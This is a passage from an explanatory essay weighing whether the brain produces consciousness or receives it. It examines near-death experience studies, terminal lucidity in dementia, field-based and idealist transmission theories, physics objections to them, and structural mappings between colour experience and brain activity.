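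Greyson and his colleague Marieta Pehlivanova published a reply, summarised in UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say*. They argue that neurological hallucinations usually involve one sense and soon fade, while people who have near-death experiences recall sights, sounds, smells and touch for decades. This is a weak objection to a model that draws on psychedelics, since people on those drugs can also have elaborate experiences and remember them for years. Their objection about leaving the body is better. Martial's group cite experiments in which electrical stimulation near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes made people feel detached from their bodies, but Greyson and Pehlivanova say those people still saw normally and didn't look down on themselves from elsewhere. Martial and colleagues concede that no study has fully reproduced the out-of-body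 experiences people report near death.

### When did the experience happen?

Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel (2025), in *Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain*, argue that near-death experiences occur while the brain is shut down. After the heart stops, alpha and beta rhythms disappear in 6.5 seconds on average, and the EEG is flat within 10 to 30 seconds. Chest compressions supply little blood (5 to 10 per cent of the normal flow in dogs), and the EEG may take hours or days to return to normal after a long arrest. They also try to rule out that the experiences happen at other times. If they happened in the last moments of consciousness, patients should often remember what was going on around them in those moments, but they rarely do. They add that patients who were unconscious for a short time reported near-death experiences about as often as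 those unconscious for longer.

Neither argument is strong. People often lose their memory of the moments before they pass out, so forgetting them is not surprising. Every arrest also has one beginning and one recovery, so if the experience comes at either end, the length of the gap between them should not affect how many people have one. If it came during the gap, one might expect more people to have one when the gap is longer. How long an experience seemed to last is not a reliable guide either, since 27 of the 101 people in the 2014 study felt that everything had happened faster or slower than usual.

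Much therefore depends on patients who describe events that somebody else can date. The most famous is Pam Reynolds, whose surgeons cooled her body to about 16 degrees Celsius, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her brain to remove an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Her EEG was flat, and her brainstem stopped responding to clicks from small speakers in her ears. She later reported hearing a woman say that Reynolds's veins and arteries were small, and hearing the song "Hotel California" when she returned to her body. The surgical record and one of the surgeons confirmed these details.

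Angeli-Faez and colleagues acknowledge that both events fell outside the period when Reynolds's circulation had stopped. They infer that she was conscious in between because she told one continuous story, but a person who nods off on a train may not notice a gap either. Some patients in Lennertz's study squeezed a hand when asked, which suggests that some people can hear under anaesthesia. It is odd that Reynolds never mentioned the clicks, though people stop noticing steady noises.

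Another well-known case comes from a Dutch study of 344 cardiac patients that the cardiologist Pim van Lommel published in 2001. During resuscitation, a nurse removed a man's dentures to insert a breathing tube. He was in a coma when he arrived in the room and when he left it, yet he later described the room, the staff and where the nurse had put the dentures, and she supported his account. Nobody recorded his brain activity, and chest compressions sometimes restore enough consciousness for patients to open their eyes, groan or struggle, according to *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation*. Areas with no blood flow, low flow and increased flow may also exist side by side in the brain for a while after an arrest, according to *Lapses of the Heart*.

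Scalp electrodes could miss such an active patch. They detect activity mainly when several square centimetres of cortex work in step, and they pick up little from deep structures such as the hippocampus. Angeli-Faez and colleagues argue in response that deeper regions fail too, because patients lose their brainstem reflexes and the brain stops responding to sounds and touch. Their argument has some force, since most neuroscientists would be surprised if a small pocket of activity could produce the experience of a journey, a reunion and a review of someone's life. A production theorist who appeals to undetected activity in every case also makes production theory as hard to test as the amended transmission theory.

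Patients can only describe experiences they remember. On the usual view, brain cells store a memory by changing their connections, which takes energy that the brain lacks during cardiac arrest. If so, the brain must have stored the memory before it failed or after it recovered, and may also have constructed part of it at that time. Martial and colleagues report that coma survivors with near-death experiences were more prone to illusory memories than other coma survivors. A follower of Bergson can reply that memories were never stored in the brain, but must then explain why most people who survive a cardiac arrest remember nothing.

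Accurate reports also reach researchers more easily than inaccurate ones. Few people would write to a researcher, or publish a case, about a patient who described the wrong room. Janice Holden, who studies near-death experiences, reviewed 107 cases in which patients described their surroundings while unresponsive. Angeli-Faez and colleagues report that she rated 92 per cent as completely accurate, but that independent sources such as nurses or records corroborated only 34 per cent. An accuracy rate means little unless someone has recorded every claim before checking it, which is why the hidden pictures were a good idea.

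### Clarity at the end of dementia

Some patients with severe dementia who have not spoken sensibly for months recognise their families and talk clearly, then die within days. Researchers call this *terminal lucidity*, and use *paradoxical lucidity* for unexpected clarity in severe dementia whether or not death follows. *Lucidity*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors and carers left fewer than 70 accounts before 1975. The patients included a five-year-old boy with a brain tumour and a 91-year-old woman who had had two strokes. In 41 of 49 cases (84 per cent), the episode came in the last week of life. This figure probably exaggerates the link with death, because a lucid episode makes a better story when the patient dies soon afterwards.

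In 2021 the psychologist Alexander Batthyány and Greyson published 124 cases of lucid episodes in people with dementia, collected through a questionnaire for carers. In more than 80 per cent, the witness described a complete return of memory, orientation and speech. But only people who had seen such an episode had a reason to fill in the questionnaire, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the episodes are.

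*A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025) enrolled patients first, then had their main carers log any lucid episodes. Of 1,405 suitable patients in New York, all with a life expectancy of under a year, 151 took part. The carers of 93 patients (62 per cent) reported at least one lucid episode, with 267 episodes in all. In about two thirds of the episodes the patient understood what was going on, in about a third old memories came back, and in just over a quarter the patient regained a practical ability.

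The 62 per cent may be too high, because families who had already seen such moments had more reason to join. If none of the other suitable patients had an episode, the rate would be about 7 per cent (93 out of 1,405). The logs also record what carers perceived, and a daughter may hear more in her father's words than a stranger would. Tollock's group classed 4 per cent of the episodes, about 11, as terminal lucidity. They defined this by memories that resembled near-death experiences rather than by how soon the patient died, so their figure can't be compared with the 84 per cent in the older collections. Still, most lucid moments in their study were evidently not dramatic farewells and seemed to follow music, anniversaries, distress or a change of medicine.

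If even some of these reports are right, the disease had blocked abilities that it seemed to have destroyed. This fits transmission, in which an intact mind could occasionally get through a damaged receiver, but it also fits production, because a damaged brain can keep abilities that it is unable to use. In 1969 Oliver Sacks gave the drug L-dopa to patients whom an epidemic of sleeping sickness had left almost motionless for decades, and many of them began to move and talk. Their brains had kept these abilities but lacked a chemical needed to use them. In 2016 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues studied mice that had symptoms like those of early Alzheimer's disease and seemed to have forgotten a shock. When the researchers used the light technique of Ramirez's group to reactivate the cells involved, the mice froze, which showed that the memory was still in the brain and that the mice had lost only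 the ability to retrieve it.

The triggers in Tollock's study also suggest ordinary causes in the brain. Patients mostly get back what they had before, such as their children's names, whereas if decay opened Huxley's valve, we might expect their minds to widen as dementia advanced, with visions of a larger reality. Production theorists would have trouble explaining a clear conversation with someone whose brain, when examined soon afterwards, had lost the tissue it needed for language and memory. The collected cases rely on what witnesses saw and heard, so we can't tell from them whether this has ever happened.

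### Results that would change minds

Surgeons still sometimes cool patients and deliberately stop their circulation, as they did with Reynolds, and they can tell when the EEG goes flat. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a recent feasibility study, explores the question in this setting. While the EEG was flat, and only then, a computer could show one of ten pictures, chosen at random and facing the ceiling, where none of the staff could see it. Patients who said they had looked down would then pick from all ten. If the first four such patients all picked correctly, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 10,000. If other hospitals got the same result, production theorists would have to explain how the information reached the patients, as in the locked-room test with psilocybin, and also what brain activity produced the experience.

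Even if patients chose the correct pictures, their brains would have recovered, so the result would not show that experience continues after death. In *Near-Death Experiences*, Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025) name two assumptions, that consciousness is solely a product of the brain and that it ends at death. A correct choice of pictures would bear mainly on the first.

The pictures could also provide evidence that patients don't really see from above. Parnia's group wrote in 2014 that if many patients who felt they were looking down consistently missed the pictures, this would support the view that the experiences are illusions. If one in ten such patients really did see from above, fifty misses in a row would happen only about once in 200 times (0.9 to the fiftieth power). But the 2014 study found two such patients in 2,060 arrests. At that rate, researchers would need more than 50,000 arrests,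 with a picture at every one, to find fifty.

Misses would not show when the experiences happen, because someone could have a vivid experience during an arrest without seeing the room. To find out, researchers need usable brain recordings from patients who later describe an experience, and the 2023 study had none. If organised brain activity appeared in those patients during resuscitation or recovery, but not in survivors who remembered nothing, near-death researchers would lose their main reason for thinking that the experiences happen without the brain.

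## Theories of what the brain would be tuning into

If a patient named the hidden picture after her EEG had been flat, neuroscientists would want to know how the picture had reached her. An engineer can answer that kind of question about a radio. Radio waves from a station push electrons back and forth in the aerial, and a tuned circuit responds to one frequency at a time, so the listener hears one programme. Anyone who thinks the brain receives experience should likewise be able to say what arrives, how brain cells respond to it, and why each brain gets only one person's stream of experience. James wrote of a "mother sea" of consciousness and left the mechanism open, but some recent writers have tried to supply one.

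### Electromagnetic fields and light

The least exotic proposal is Rouleau and Cimino's *A Transmissive Theory of Brain Function* (2022), in which the brain receives electromagnetic fields and light. They accept that the brain produces most of its functions, and argue only that signals from outside the head cause a "limited subset" of them. Such a signal has to act on brain tissue directly, without passing through the sense organs. Rouleau and Cimino borrow James's remark that one white crow refutes the law that all crows are black, and say that one function the brain doesn't produce would refute a purely productive model.

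Rouleau and Cimino's main candidate is the Earth's electromagnetic field. Lightning around the globe makes it resonate at about 7.8 cycles a second, within the range of the brain's theta and alpha rhythms. They cite studies in which people's brain waves moved in step with the field, and others in which alpha rhythms weakened when copper shielding kept outside fields away. They also cite experiments in which chemically preserved human brains still amplified theta and alpha frequencies when researchers passed currents or fields through them. They infer that the tissue may filter signals simply because of what it is made of and how it is folded. If so, the filtering is not enough for experience, since a preserved brain presumably has none.

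To test the idea, Rouleau and Cimino suggest growing brain tissue in the laboratory with chosen cell types and numbers of layers. Researchers would expose it to fields of many frequencies, record its response, and then stop the cells firing with tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish. If the tissue still favoured the same frequencies, the effect would come from the material rather than from the cells' firing. Rouleau and Cimino acknowledge that nobody can assess subjective experience in such tissue, so the tests could show that brains pick up signals but not that they pick up experience.

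The journal published its reviewers' reports on *A Transmissive Theory of Brain Function*. One reviewer liked the paper but thought it exaggerated how far neurons can influence each other through their fields, and wanted a passage on "God experiences" removed. The other recommended rejection, even after revisions, saying the paper added little to what was known. This reviewer pointed out that weak electric fields can shift a neuron's voltage without making it fire. The reviewer also argued that if brain tissue filtered incoming fields, weak fields applied near the head should clearly affect the brain, and said they do nothing.

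A more basic problem is that Rouleau and Cimino's definition is too broad. A strong magnetic coil held over the part of the brain that controls the thumb makes the thumb twitch. The signal comes from outside and acts directly on the brain, so it meets the definition. It doesn't transmit an experience, though, and no production theorist denies that magnets can make neurons fire. The Earth's magnetic field is also almost the same for two people on a sofa, one looking at a red cup and the other remembering a holiday, so the difference between their experiences has to come from their brains. And when researchers record the brain's magnetic fields in rooms that keep out most of the Earth's field and its fluctuations, volunteers still see and hear as usual.

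Khatib, Robinson and Yassin (2026) build on the proposal in *A bioelectromagnetic hypothesis of chronic primary pain*. They suggest that some chronic pain begins with a disturbance where consciousness meets the brain, though they grant that the transmissive theory is a minority position. They rely heavily on Johnjoe McFadden's theory, which links consciousness to the electromagnetic field that the brain's own neurons create. That makes his theory closer to production or identity than to transmission, so evidence for it wouldn't show that the brain receives anything.

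### Keppler and the zero-point field

According to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electricity, the electromagnetic field fluctuates randomly even in empty space at absolute zero. Physicists call these fluctuations the *zero-point field*. They describe the electromagnetic field as a collection of *modes*, each a possible wave with its own frequency. The physicist Joachim Keppler thinks that the zero-point field carries consciousness. In an early version of his theory, *A new perspective on the functioning of the brain* (Keppler, 2013) described the brain as an instrument that filters sensations and emotions out of the field, an idea he drew partly from Eastern philosophy.

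He has since worked out how the brain might do this. The account in *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* (Keppler, 2025) concerns *microcolumns*, groups of about 100 neurons that stand side by side in the cortex, each about 30 thousandths of a millimetre wide. It has three stages:

1. Neurons store glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, in tiny packets. Keppler calculates that the glutamate there is just concentrated enough to resonate with field modes of 7.8 trillion cycles a second, and that the resonance makes those modes stronger.
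2. When many connections in a microcolumn release glutamate at once, the effect spreads. About 100 billion glutamate molecules enter a single shared quantum state, and the strengthened modes shift down to microwave frequencies, near 30 billion cycles a second. The calculated width of the shared state is about the width of a microcolumn.
3. The microwaves act on channels in the neurons' membranes and so regulate how often the neurons fire. This keeps the cortex near a tipping point, where a small event can set off a wave of activity of almost any size.

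Recordings suggest that the waking brain operates near such a tipping point and moves away from it under anaesthesia. Keppler infers that consciousness requires resonance with the zero-point field.

To this theory about neurons, Keppler (2024), in *Laying the foundations for a theory of consciousness*, adds the postulate that the field is itself sentient and that its modes correspond to qualities of experience. In the latest version, Keppler (2026), in *Toward a true understanding of consciousness*, gives the field two aspects, physical from the outside and experiential from the inside. Undisturbed, the field is an undifferentiated consciousness. When a brain strengthens certain modes, it activates the corresponding qualities, much as singing into an open piano makes the matching strings sound. The field is already present in the brain, so nothing has to travel there.

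Heat is an obvious difficulty. The zero-point energy of a mode is half a quantum, where a quantum is the smallest amount of energy the mode can gain or lose. According to the standard formula for heat radiation, body heat adds an average of 0.43 of a quantum to a mode of 7.8 trillion cycles a second. Random heat is therefore almost as strong at this frequency as the field that is supposed to organise the glutamate. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states like those proposed for neurons would fall apart in less than a trillionth of a second. Keppler replies that such calculations leave out the zero-point field. In his model, the shared state has less energy than the separate molecules would have, so breaking it takes energy, and only the molecules at its edge are exposed to collisions. He could be right, but his reply depends on the same model that predicts the state,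 and the direct measurement of the glutamate that he recommends has not yet been made.

Keppler's predictions are unusually specific for this field. One is that glutamate should give off faint pulses of light as it enters the shared state. Researchers have found that concentrated glutamate increases the light from mouse brains, which Keppler counts as support for his theory. But Rouleau and Cimino link such light to the ordinary chemistry of cells, so a production theorist can expect it too. Keppler wants future experiments to measure the energies of the pulses, which would be a better test.

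Keppler also makes a riskier prediction. Only waves that fit the gap can exist between two conducting plates, much as a guitar string can sound only certain notes. He proposes surrounding blocks of nine microcolumns in a rodent's touch cortex with plates spaced to exclude the crucial modes. The activity there should move away from the tipping point, and the animal should stop feeling touch on the matching part of its body. If the method proved safe, human volunteers could later say what they felt. Nobody has done the experiment. The plates might cut connections that the cortex needs to work at all, so researchers would need a comparison group with plates spaced to exclude some other frequency. Most neuroscientists would be very surprised if only the predicted spacing abolished touch.

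Even then, the result would show only that experience needs the zero-point field, as it needs oxygen, not that the field is itself experiential. Keppler's case for an experiential field is philosophical. He argues that physicalists can't solve the hard problem, but that it disappears if the brain excites something already experiential. But he removes the problem only by assuming that experience exists in the field, and someone could make the same assumption about neurons firing and leave the field out. According to The Debrief's *scientists investigate quantum consciousness but the brain may still defy physics* (2026), Xun Ma and Aoping Wang reviewed quantum theories of consciousness and found them increasingly testable, but concluded that none had overcome the obstacles to explaining subjective experience.

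### Kastrup's universal mind

Kastrup, who argued against physicalism from the psychedelic scans, also proposes a theory called *analytic idealism*. On this view there is one universal consciousness, and everything that exists is a process in it. People and other living things are parts of that consciousness that have become closed off from the rest, each with its own inner life. A living body, including its brain, is what that inner life looks like to another living thing.

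Kastrup compares a person to a whirlpool in a stream. The whirlpool is water moving in a pattern that stays in one place. It doesn't make the water or receive it the way a radio receives a signal. Strictly speaking, then, his theory has no signal and no receiver, though people often list him among the transmission theorists. It more closely resembles identity theory, since on both views a brain process and an experience are not two things. The two theories differ on which description gives the underlying reality.

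Analytic idealism can easily explain the evidence from brain damage. If the brain is the outward appearance of a mind, a change in the mind should show up as a change in the brain, and a surgeon's electrode is one mental process disturbing another. But Kastrup's argument also depends on reduced brain activity accompanying richer experience under psychedelics. He explains this by saying that some brain activity is the outward appearance of the barrier between a person and the universal mind, so less activity can mean a weaker barrier. In ordinary seeing and dreaming, though, a more vivid experience usually goes with more activity somewhere in the brain. If brain activity can be the appearance of an experience in one case and of the barrier in another, the theory is compatible with either a rise or a fall in activity when experience becomes richer.

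### Koch's change of mind

Kastrup's view has an unexpected ally in Koch, who launched the modern search for neural correlates with Crick. In 2023 Koch conceded a bet he had made with Chalmers 25 years earlier that neuroscientists would have identified the neural basis of consciousness by then. In March 2026 he spoke at the South by Southwest festival about a mystical experience of his own. According to the Allen Institute's *what extreme experience can teach us about consciousness*, he used it to question whether physics and biology alone can explain consciousness.

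He took this further in April at a symposium in Porto. The organisers' announcement, *Consciousness* (Bial Foundation, 2026), listed three difficulties he would discuss: reducing experience to physical mechanisms, saying what is "real" in light of modern physics, and explaining near-death experiences, mystical states and terminal lucidity. It described him as arguing that scientists should reconsider idealism and panpsychism. *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026) reports that Koch has since turned to analytic idealism, and that he suggests the brain may filter or shape consciousness instead of producing it.

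Koch accepts that injury, disease, anaesthesia and electrical stimulation can alter or abolish awareness. He mentions physics because physicists have had to give up deep assumptions before, and he thinks neuroscientists may have to do the same. He doesn't claim that quantum physics explains consciousness.

His own change of mind began several years ago on a beach, where the boundary between himself and the world seemed to dissolve. In an unpublished essay he calls this "the most meaningful" experience of his life. He rightly does not offer it as scientific evidence, because a production theorist also expects the sense of a boundary to depend on the brain and sometimes to fail. He adds, fairly, that a science of consciousness has to explain such experiences along with ordinary ones. The lost bet supports idealism even less, because if the brain is a filter, researchers would have to look for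 the parts that do the filtering in the same way they look for parts that produce consciousness.

Koch's position is also less settled than the headlines suggest. The Bial Foundation still describes him as an advocate of integrated information theory. On that theory, the brain's structure fixes what a person experiences, so it is hard to see what the brain would receive from outside. Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating consciousness*, consider the theory compatible with both idealism and physicalism, so Koch can hold it along with Kastrup's view but can't use it as a reason for that view.

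### Does physics leave room for an outside mind?

The physicist Sean Carroll has argued, most fully in his book *The Big Picture* (2016), that nothing unknown to physics can be acting on our neurons. Neurons consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, so anything that changes what a neuron does has to push on those particles. In quantum field theory, every field has a particle that goes with it. If a new particle can push on an electron, then an electron colliding with its antiparticle can also create the new particle. Physicists have been colliding these particles for decades and would have found the new one unless it was too heavy to make or interacted too weakly to notice. But a very heavy particle exerts a force only over distances far smaller than an atom, and a force too weak to show up in such experiments is too weak to affect a neuron. Carroll accepts that much of physics remains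 undiscovered, such as the nature of dark matter, but denies that any of it matters to how brains work.

This is a serious objection to the neurophysiologist John Eccles's proposal that mental particles called "psychons" act on the brain. Rouleau and Cimino mention the idea with some sympathy but note that nobody has measured a psychon. In 1992, Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck tried to avoid the need for a new force by suggesting that the mind alters the probability that a neuron will release its chemical messenger. But quantum theory already specifies such probabilities, so it would be false inside brains if the mind changed them. Nobody has found such an effect, although in principle someone could look for it.

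Carroll's argument doesn't apply to Rouleau and Cimino's own theory, because that theory relies on electromagnetism, a known force. Physicists can therefore calculate how strong the incoming signals are and whether they could have the effects the theory proposes.

Keppler and Kastrup avoid Carroll's objection in another way. Both can say that physics correctly describes how things behave and that consciousness is what those things are in themselves. This requires no extra force, and Keppler stresses that his theory leaves the physical world causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. But this reply rules out much of what made transmission attractive to James, Broad and Huxley. If a medium is to report something she learned from a wider mind, her neurons have to move her lips differently than they otherwise would have, and something has to cause that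 difference. A transmission theorist can therefore avoid Carroll's objection only by accepting that the outside mind never changes what anybody says.

Carroll's argument doesn't show that the brain produces experience. A world in which the known laws govern every particle could still be Kastrup's world.

### Why are minds separate?

Two radios tuned to the same station play the same programme, but no two people seem to have the same stream of experience. If each brain had its own station, there would be more than eight billion stations, and a new one would start whenever a brain develops. The simplest explanation of that would be that the brain produces the experience itself.

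Keppler has the most detailed answer. In his theory the field is everywhere, but each brain strengthens its own set of modes, and he says that this mechanism "opens a route" around the problem of how small experiences combine into one. But two microcolumns ten centimetres apart in one person's head strengthen modes of the same field as a third in the head of someone leaning on her shoulder. Keppler has to explain why the first two contribute to one experience and the third doesn't. He can say that the modes in one head are strongly correlated because their microcolumns interact. They interact through nerve fibres, however, so neurons rather than the field determine where one mind ends and another begins, as a production theorist would also say.

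Some evidence suggests that the wiring does matter. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami. Their family and doctors report that one can sense some of what the other sees or feels, yet each has her own personality. The twins show that the boundary between two people can be partly open where their brains connect.

Kastrup appeals instead to dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient seems to have several personalities. One German patient had personalities who seemed to be blind. When one of them was in control, her brain no longer gave its usual electrical response to visual patterns, but the response returned when a sighted personality took over. Kastrup thinks the universal mind divides into people in a similar way. The comparison would be more convincing if we knew that a patient's personalities can have experiences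 at the same time, each unaware of the others. Also, a patient's brain has parts that can stop communicating, and Kastrup would have to explain what could play this role in the universal mind before there were any brains.

*The theory of psychic quanta* proposes a "psychic field" with elementary units. In this theory, an individual consciousness arises when one of these units becomes anchored in a living thing, with the brain as a "receiver-transducer". This avoids the problem of why minds are separate only by assuming separate units. The theory also extends some degree of anchoring to plants and microorganisms because they respond to light or chemicals, which makes it hard to say what would count as having no mind.

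Integrated information theory has a rule for separating minds that doesn't need an outside source. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest degree of integration counts as conscious. Two people in conversation influence each other much less than the parts of each brain influence one another, so by this rule there are two minds, not one. Whether or not the rule is correct, it shows that a theory can explain the separateness of minds in terms of how brains are organised.

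### A receiver that behaves like a generator

Rouleau and Cimino concede that if the brain were a receiver, a production theory would "perfectly predict" what happens when the brain is damaged and then repaired. With a radio, their own example, an engineer can settle the question independently by detecting the broadcast with another instrument while the radio is broken. She could also put a working radio in a metal box, which would silence it without damaging it. A theory of the brain as a receiver becomes testable when it allows a similar experiment. Keppler's plates serve the same purpose as the metal box. Rouleau and Cimino can shield people from outside fields, though volunteers in shielded rooms have ordinary experiences, which suggests that any effect on consciousness is small.

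Kastrup's theory allows neither test, because no instrument could detect the universal mind separately and no shielding could block it. The theory could still be true, but it is harder to refute than identity theory, because Kastrup could accept either finding a clear experience in a brain with no activity or never finding one.

Murray and colleagues label both filter theories and quantum theories "speculative; contested as unfalsifiable". The label fairly describes the general idea that the brain limits a consciousness beyond it. But they define filter theories as starting from idealism, which leaves out Rouleau and Cimino. The label is also too harsh for Keppler's theory. The theory is certainly speculative, but if his plates excluded the right modes and a rodent still felt a touch, that would count heavily against it.

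## Experiments that match the structure of experience to the brain

Neuroscientists can say a good deal about why orange looks more like red than like blue, because they can compare the relations among experiences with those among brain states. Theories that place the source of experience outside the brain explain little about this. Chalmers expected the comparison to work for colour, which is still where researchers have taken it furthest.

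### What colour science has explained

In the 1660s Isaac Newton passed sunlight through a prism and saw it spread into colours that always came in the same order. Physicists later explained the order by wavelength, which runs from about 700 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) at the red end to about 400 at the violet end. Wavelength explains why neighbouring colours in a rainbow look alike, but not other features of colour experience. Lyre (2022) points out in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* that the rainbow contains no purple, although purple looks similar to both red and blue. A mixture of red and green light also looks yellow, even if it contains none of the wavelengths that look yellow on their own.

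In the 1850s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell studied colour mixtures with a spinning disc fitted with sectors of coloured paper, which blended when the disc turned fast enough. He adjusted the sectors until two blends looked the same to an observer, and found that people could match nearly any colour with some mixture of three others. Maxwell drew this as a triangle, with the three colours at the corners and every mixture at its balance point, so that half red and half green falls midway along one side. Different lights can look exactly alike, and the triangle explains this by placing their mixtures at the same point. It also shows that specifying a colour takes three numbers, two for its place in the triangle and one for brightness. But Maxwell's data were judgements about what looked the same, so they didn't show what the eye had three of.

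Cones, the light-sensitive cells that we use in daylight, turned out to explain Maxwell's matches and the three dimensions of colour. Most people have three kinds, which respond most strongly at about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so different lights can have the same effect on it. If a pure yellow light makes the long-wavelength cones respond with 10 units and the middle-wavelength cones with 8, then a red light that gives 6 and 2, added to a green light that gives 4 and 6, has the same effect. The brain receives the same signals, so the two lights look identical. Cones also explain why people who lack one kind confuse colours that others tell apart, and why no single wavelength looks purple. Red and blue light together stimulate the long- and short-wavelength cones much more than the middle ones, which no single wavelength does.

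Cones alone don't explain why many colours look both reddish and yellowish while none, in ordinary life, looks both reddish and greenish. In the 1870s the physiologist Ewald Hering drew attention to this and proposed that the visual system works with opposed pairs, red against green and yellow against blue. Researchers later found cells in the retina and the thalamus that subtract one cone signal from another. A cell that subtracts the middle-wavelength signal from the long-wavelength one can fire above or below its resting rate, but not both at once. This *opponent coding* helps explain why colours have opposites, and why a long look at a red patch leaves a greenish afterimage. The fit is loose, though, because the colours that drive these cells most strongly aren't quite the red, green, yellow and blue that people pick out as pure. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint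 on neural correlates of consciousness*, also mention an experiment in which people apparently did see a reddish green.

A red cup still looks red when we move it from noon daylight to lamplight, although the light it sends to the eye changes a great deal. Zeki found cells in area V4 of the monkey's cortex that respond to the colour a surface appears to have, whereas many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to the wavelengths that reach the eye. This finding begins to explain why colours look stable. It also fits evidence from patients, in whom injuries to this part of the cortex can remove colour from vision and electrical current applied there can make them see colour.

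### Comparing two maps

Each of these explanations ties one feature of colour experience to one kind of cell. To compare the whole arrangement at once, researchers use a *quality space*, which is a map on which the distance between two points stands for how different two experiences seem. The method has four steps:

1. Volunteers rate how similar many pairs of colours look, or say when they can just notice a difference.
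2. A computer places the colours on a map, with similar ones close together and dissimilar ones far apart.
3. Researchers show the colours to someone in a scanner, record a pattern of activity for each, and make a second map from how much the patterns differ.
4. They compare the two maps.

Neural maps share only relations with experience, so nobody expects the neurons for orange to be orange. A weather map works the same way, with its lines close together where the air pressure changes steeply.

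Fink and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2009 study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. Brouwer and Heeger chose eight colours of equal lightness from a standard colour map, on which distances are designed to match perceived differences. The colours formed an evenly spaced ring centred on grey. Volunteers viewed them in a scanner, and the researchers reduced the activity patterns in each visual area to a flat map. In V4 the colours again formed a closed ring, with red closer to orange than to green. They formed no such ring in the primary visual cortex and were scattered at random in MT+, an area that deals mainly with motion.

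Eight points can be arranged around a ring in 2,520 different orders, so V4 is unlikely to match the order of the colour circle by chance. In 2013, Brouwer and Heeger used a different colour map, compared V4 with three earlier visual areas, and again found that V4 was the best match.

Activity in the primary visual cortex was a better guide than activity in V4 to which colour a volunteer was looking at, but the primary visual cortex seems to keep colours distinct without arranging them as people experience them. Fink and colleagues conclude that it processes colour at a stage before the experience, and that V4 is the best current candidate for the correlate of colour experience. This agrees with what Logothetis found in monkeys using a different method. However, V4's match to the structure of experience was only approximate, and a scanner averages over many thousands of cells, so a finer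 instrument might find the ring of colours in other places too.

### Swapping red and yellow

Two people could rate the distances between colors identically and still experience the colors differently. Suppose Ann rates red and orange as 1 apart, orange and yellow as 1 apart, and red and yellow as 2 apart. Suppose Beth has Ann's yellow experience when she looks at a tomato and Ann's red experience when she looks at a lemon. Beth calls the tomato "red" because everyone taught her that word. She rates the tomato and the lemon as 2 apart, and an orange as 1 apart from each. These distances match Ann's, so they can't show which woman has which experience. A brain map with the same three distances can't show it either.

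An *automorphism* is a rearrangement that keeps every relation the same. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, states that structure is enough to identify each experience exactly when the only automorphism is the trivial one, which leaves everything where it is.

Real colours have far fewer symmetries than the example. Lyre notes that people can tell apart more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue. Red can also become more saturated than yellow, which puts it further from white. If the map includes white, at a distance of 2 from yellow, 2.5 from orange and 3 from red, Ann will say that the lemon is closer to white than the tomato is. If Beth has the two colours swapped, she will say the opposite, and a psychologist can easily detect the difference. Kleiner adds that the standard map of colour experience is very uneven and may have none of the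 symmetries that philosophers' stories about swapped colours need.

Lyre also argues that someone with inverted colours would find that sight and touch disagreed, since dark things warm up more in the sun than light things do. This seems less convincing, because someone with inverted colours from birth would learn to link colour and warmth the other way round. Lyre concedes that no structural argument can rule out a person whose colours are wholly unlike ours but stand in the same relations to one another. A colour map cannot settle whether such a person is possible, because that depends on whether there is more to an experience than its relations.

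### Do other people have the same map?

Psychologists usually compare two people's colour maps by matching their answers to the same colour samples. An early version of *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that this method assumes a sample gives both people the same experience, and so rules out in advance that one person's red is another's blue. It proposes removing the labels that identify the samples and having a computer look for the pairing of points that best preserves the distances within each map, as someone might fit together two tracings of the same coastline without place names.

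In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used similarity judgements for 93 colours (4,278 possible pairs) to compare maps of colour similarity from different groups of people with typical colour vision. The maps lined up correctly without labels. This supports Lyre's point about asymmetry, because a map with many symmetries would fit another equally well in several positions.

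People with colour blindness gave a different result. A related paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, reports a fairly high correlation of 0.57 between the distances on their map and those on the map of people with typical vision. But aligning the two maps without labels matched only 7 of the 93 colours correctly (7.53 per cent), while random pairing would match about one.

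This work suggests that people with typical vision share the same *relations* among colours, at least on average. That is a narrower claim than that they share the same colour experiences, for which *New Scientist* called the work "the strongest evidence yet", as quoted in IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. According to the University of Tokyo, the team has compared groups but still has to compare individuals. The paper on colour blindness also found correspondences between people's colour maps and one based on the answers of GPT-4, a language model. If a language model doesn't see colours, matching ratings alone may not show that people share an experience.

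Similar brain processing would provide evidence that ratings don't. In *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?*, Puiu (2025) reports that the neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels found that different people's brains process colours in surprisingly similar ways. For an identity theorist, this is good evidence that their experiences are alike too, but someone who thinks the same brain state could go with different experiences will find it less convincing.

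### Neurophenomenal structuralism

Fink and colleagues built a general position on results like these, *neurophenomenal structuralism*, which combines two claims. The first is that an experience is the one it is because of how it relates to all the others. An experience of orange, on this view, is whatever lies between red and yellow, far from turquoise, and so on. The second is that relations between brain states mirror these relations between experiences. Several brain states may correspond to a single experience, since people go on seeing colours much as before when some of their neurons die, but the relations must be preserved.

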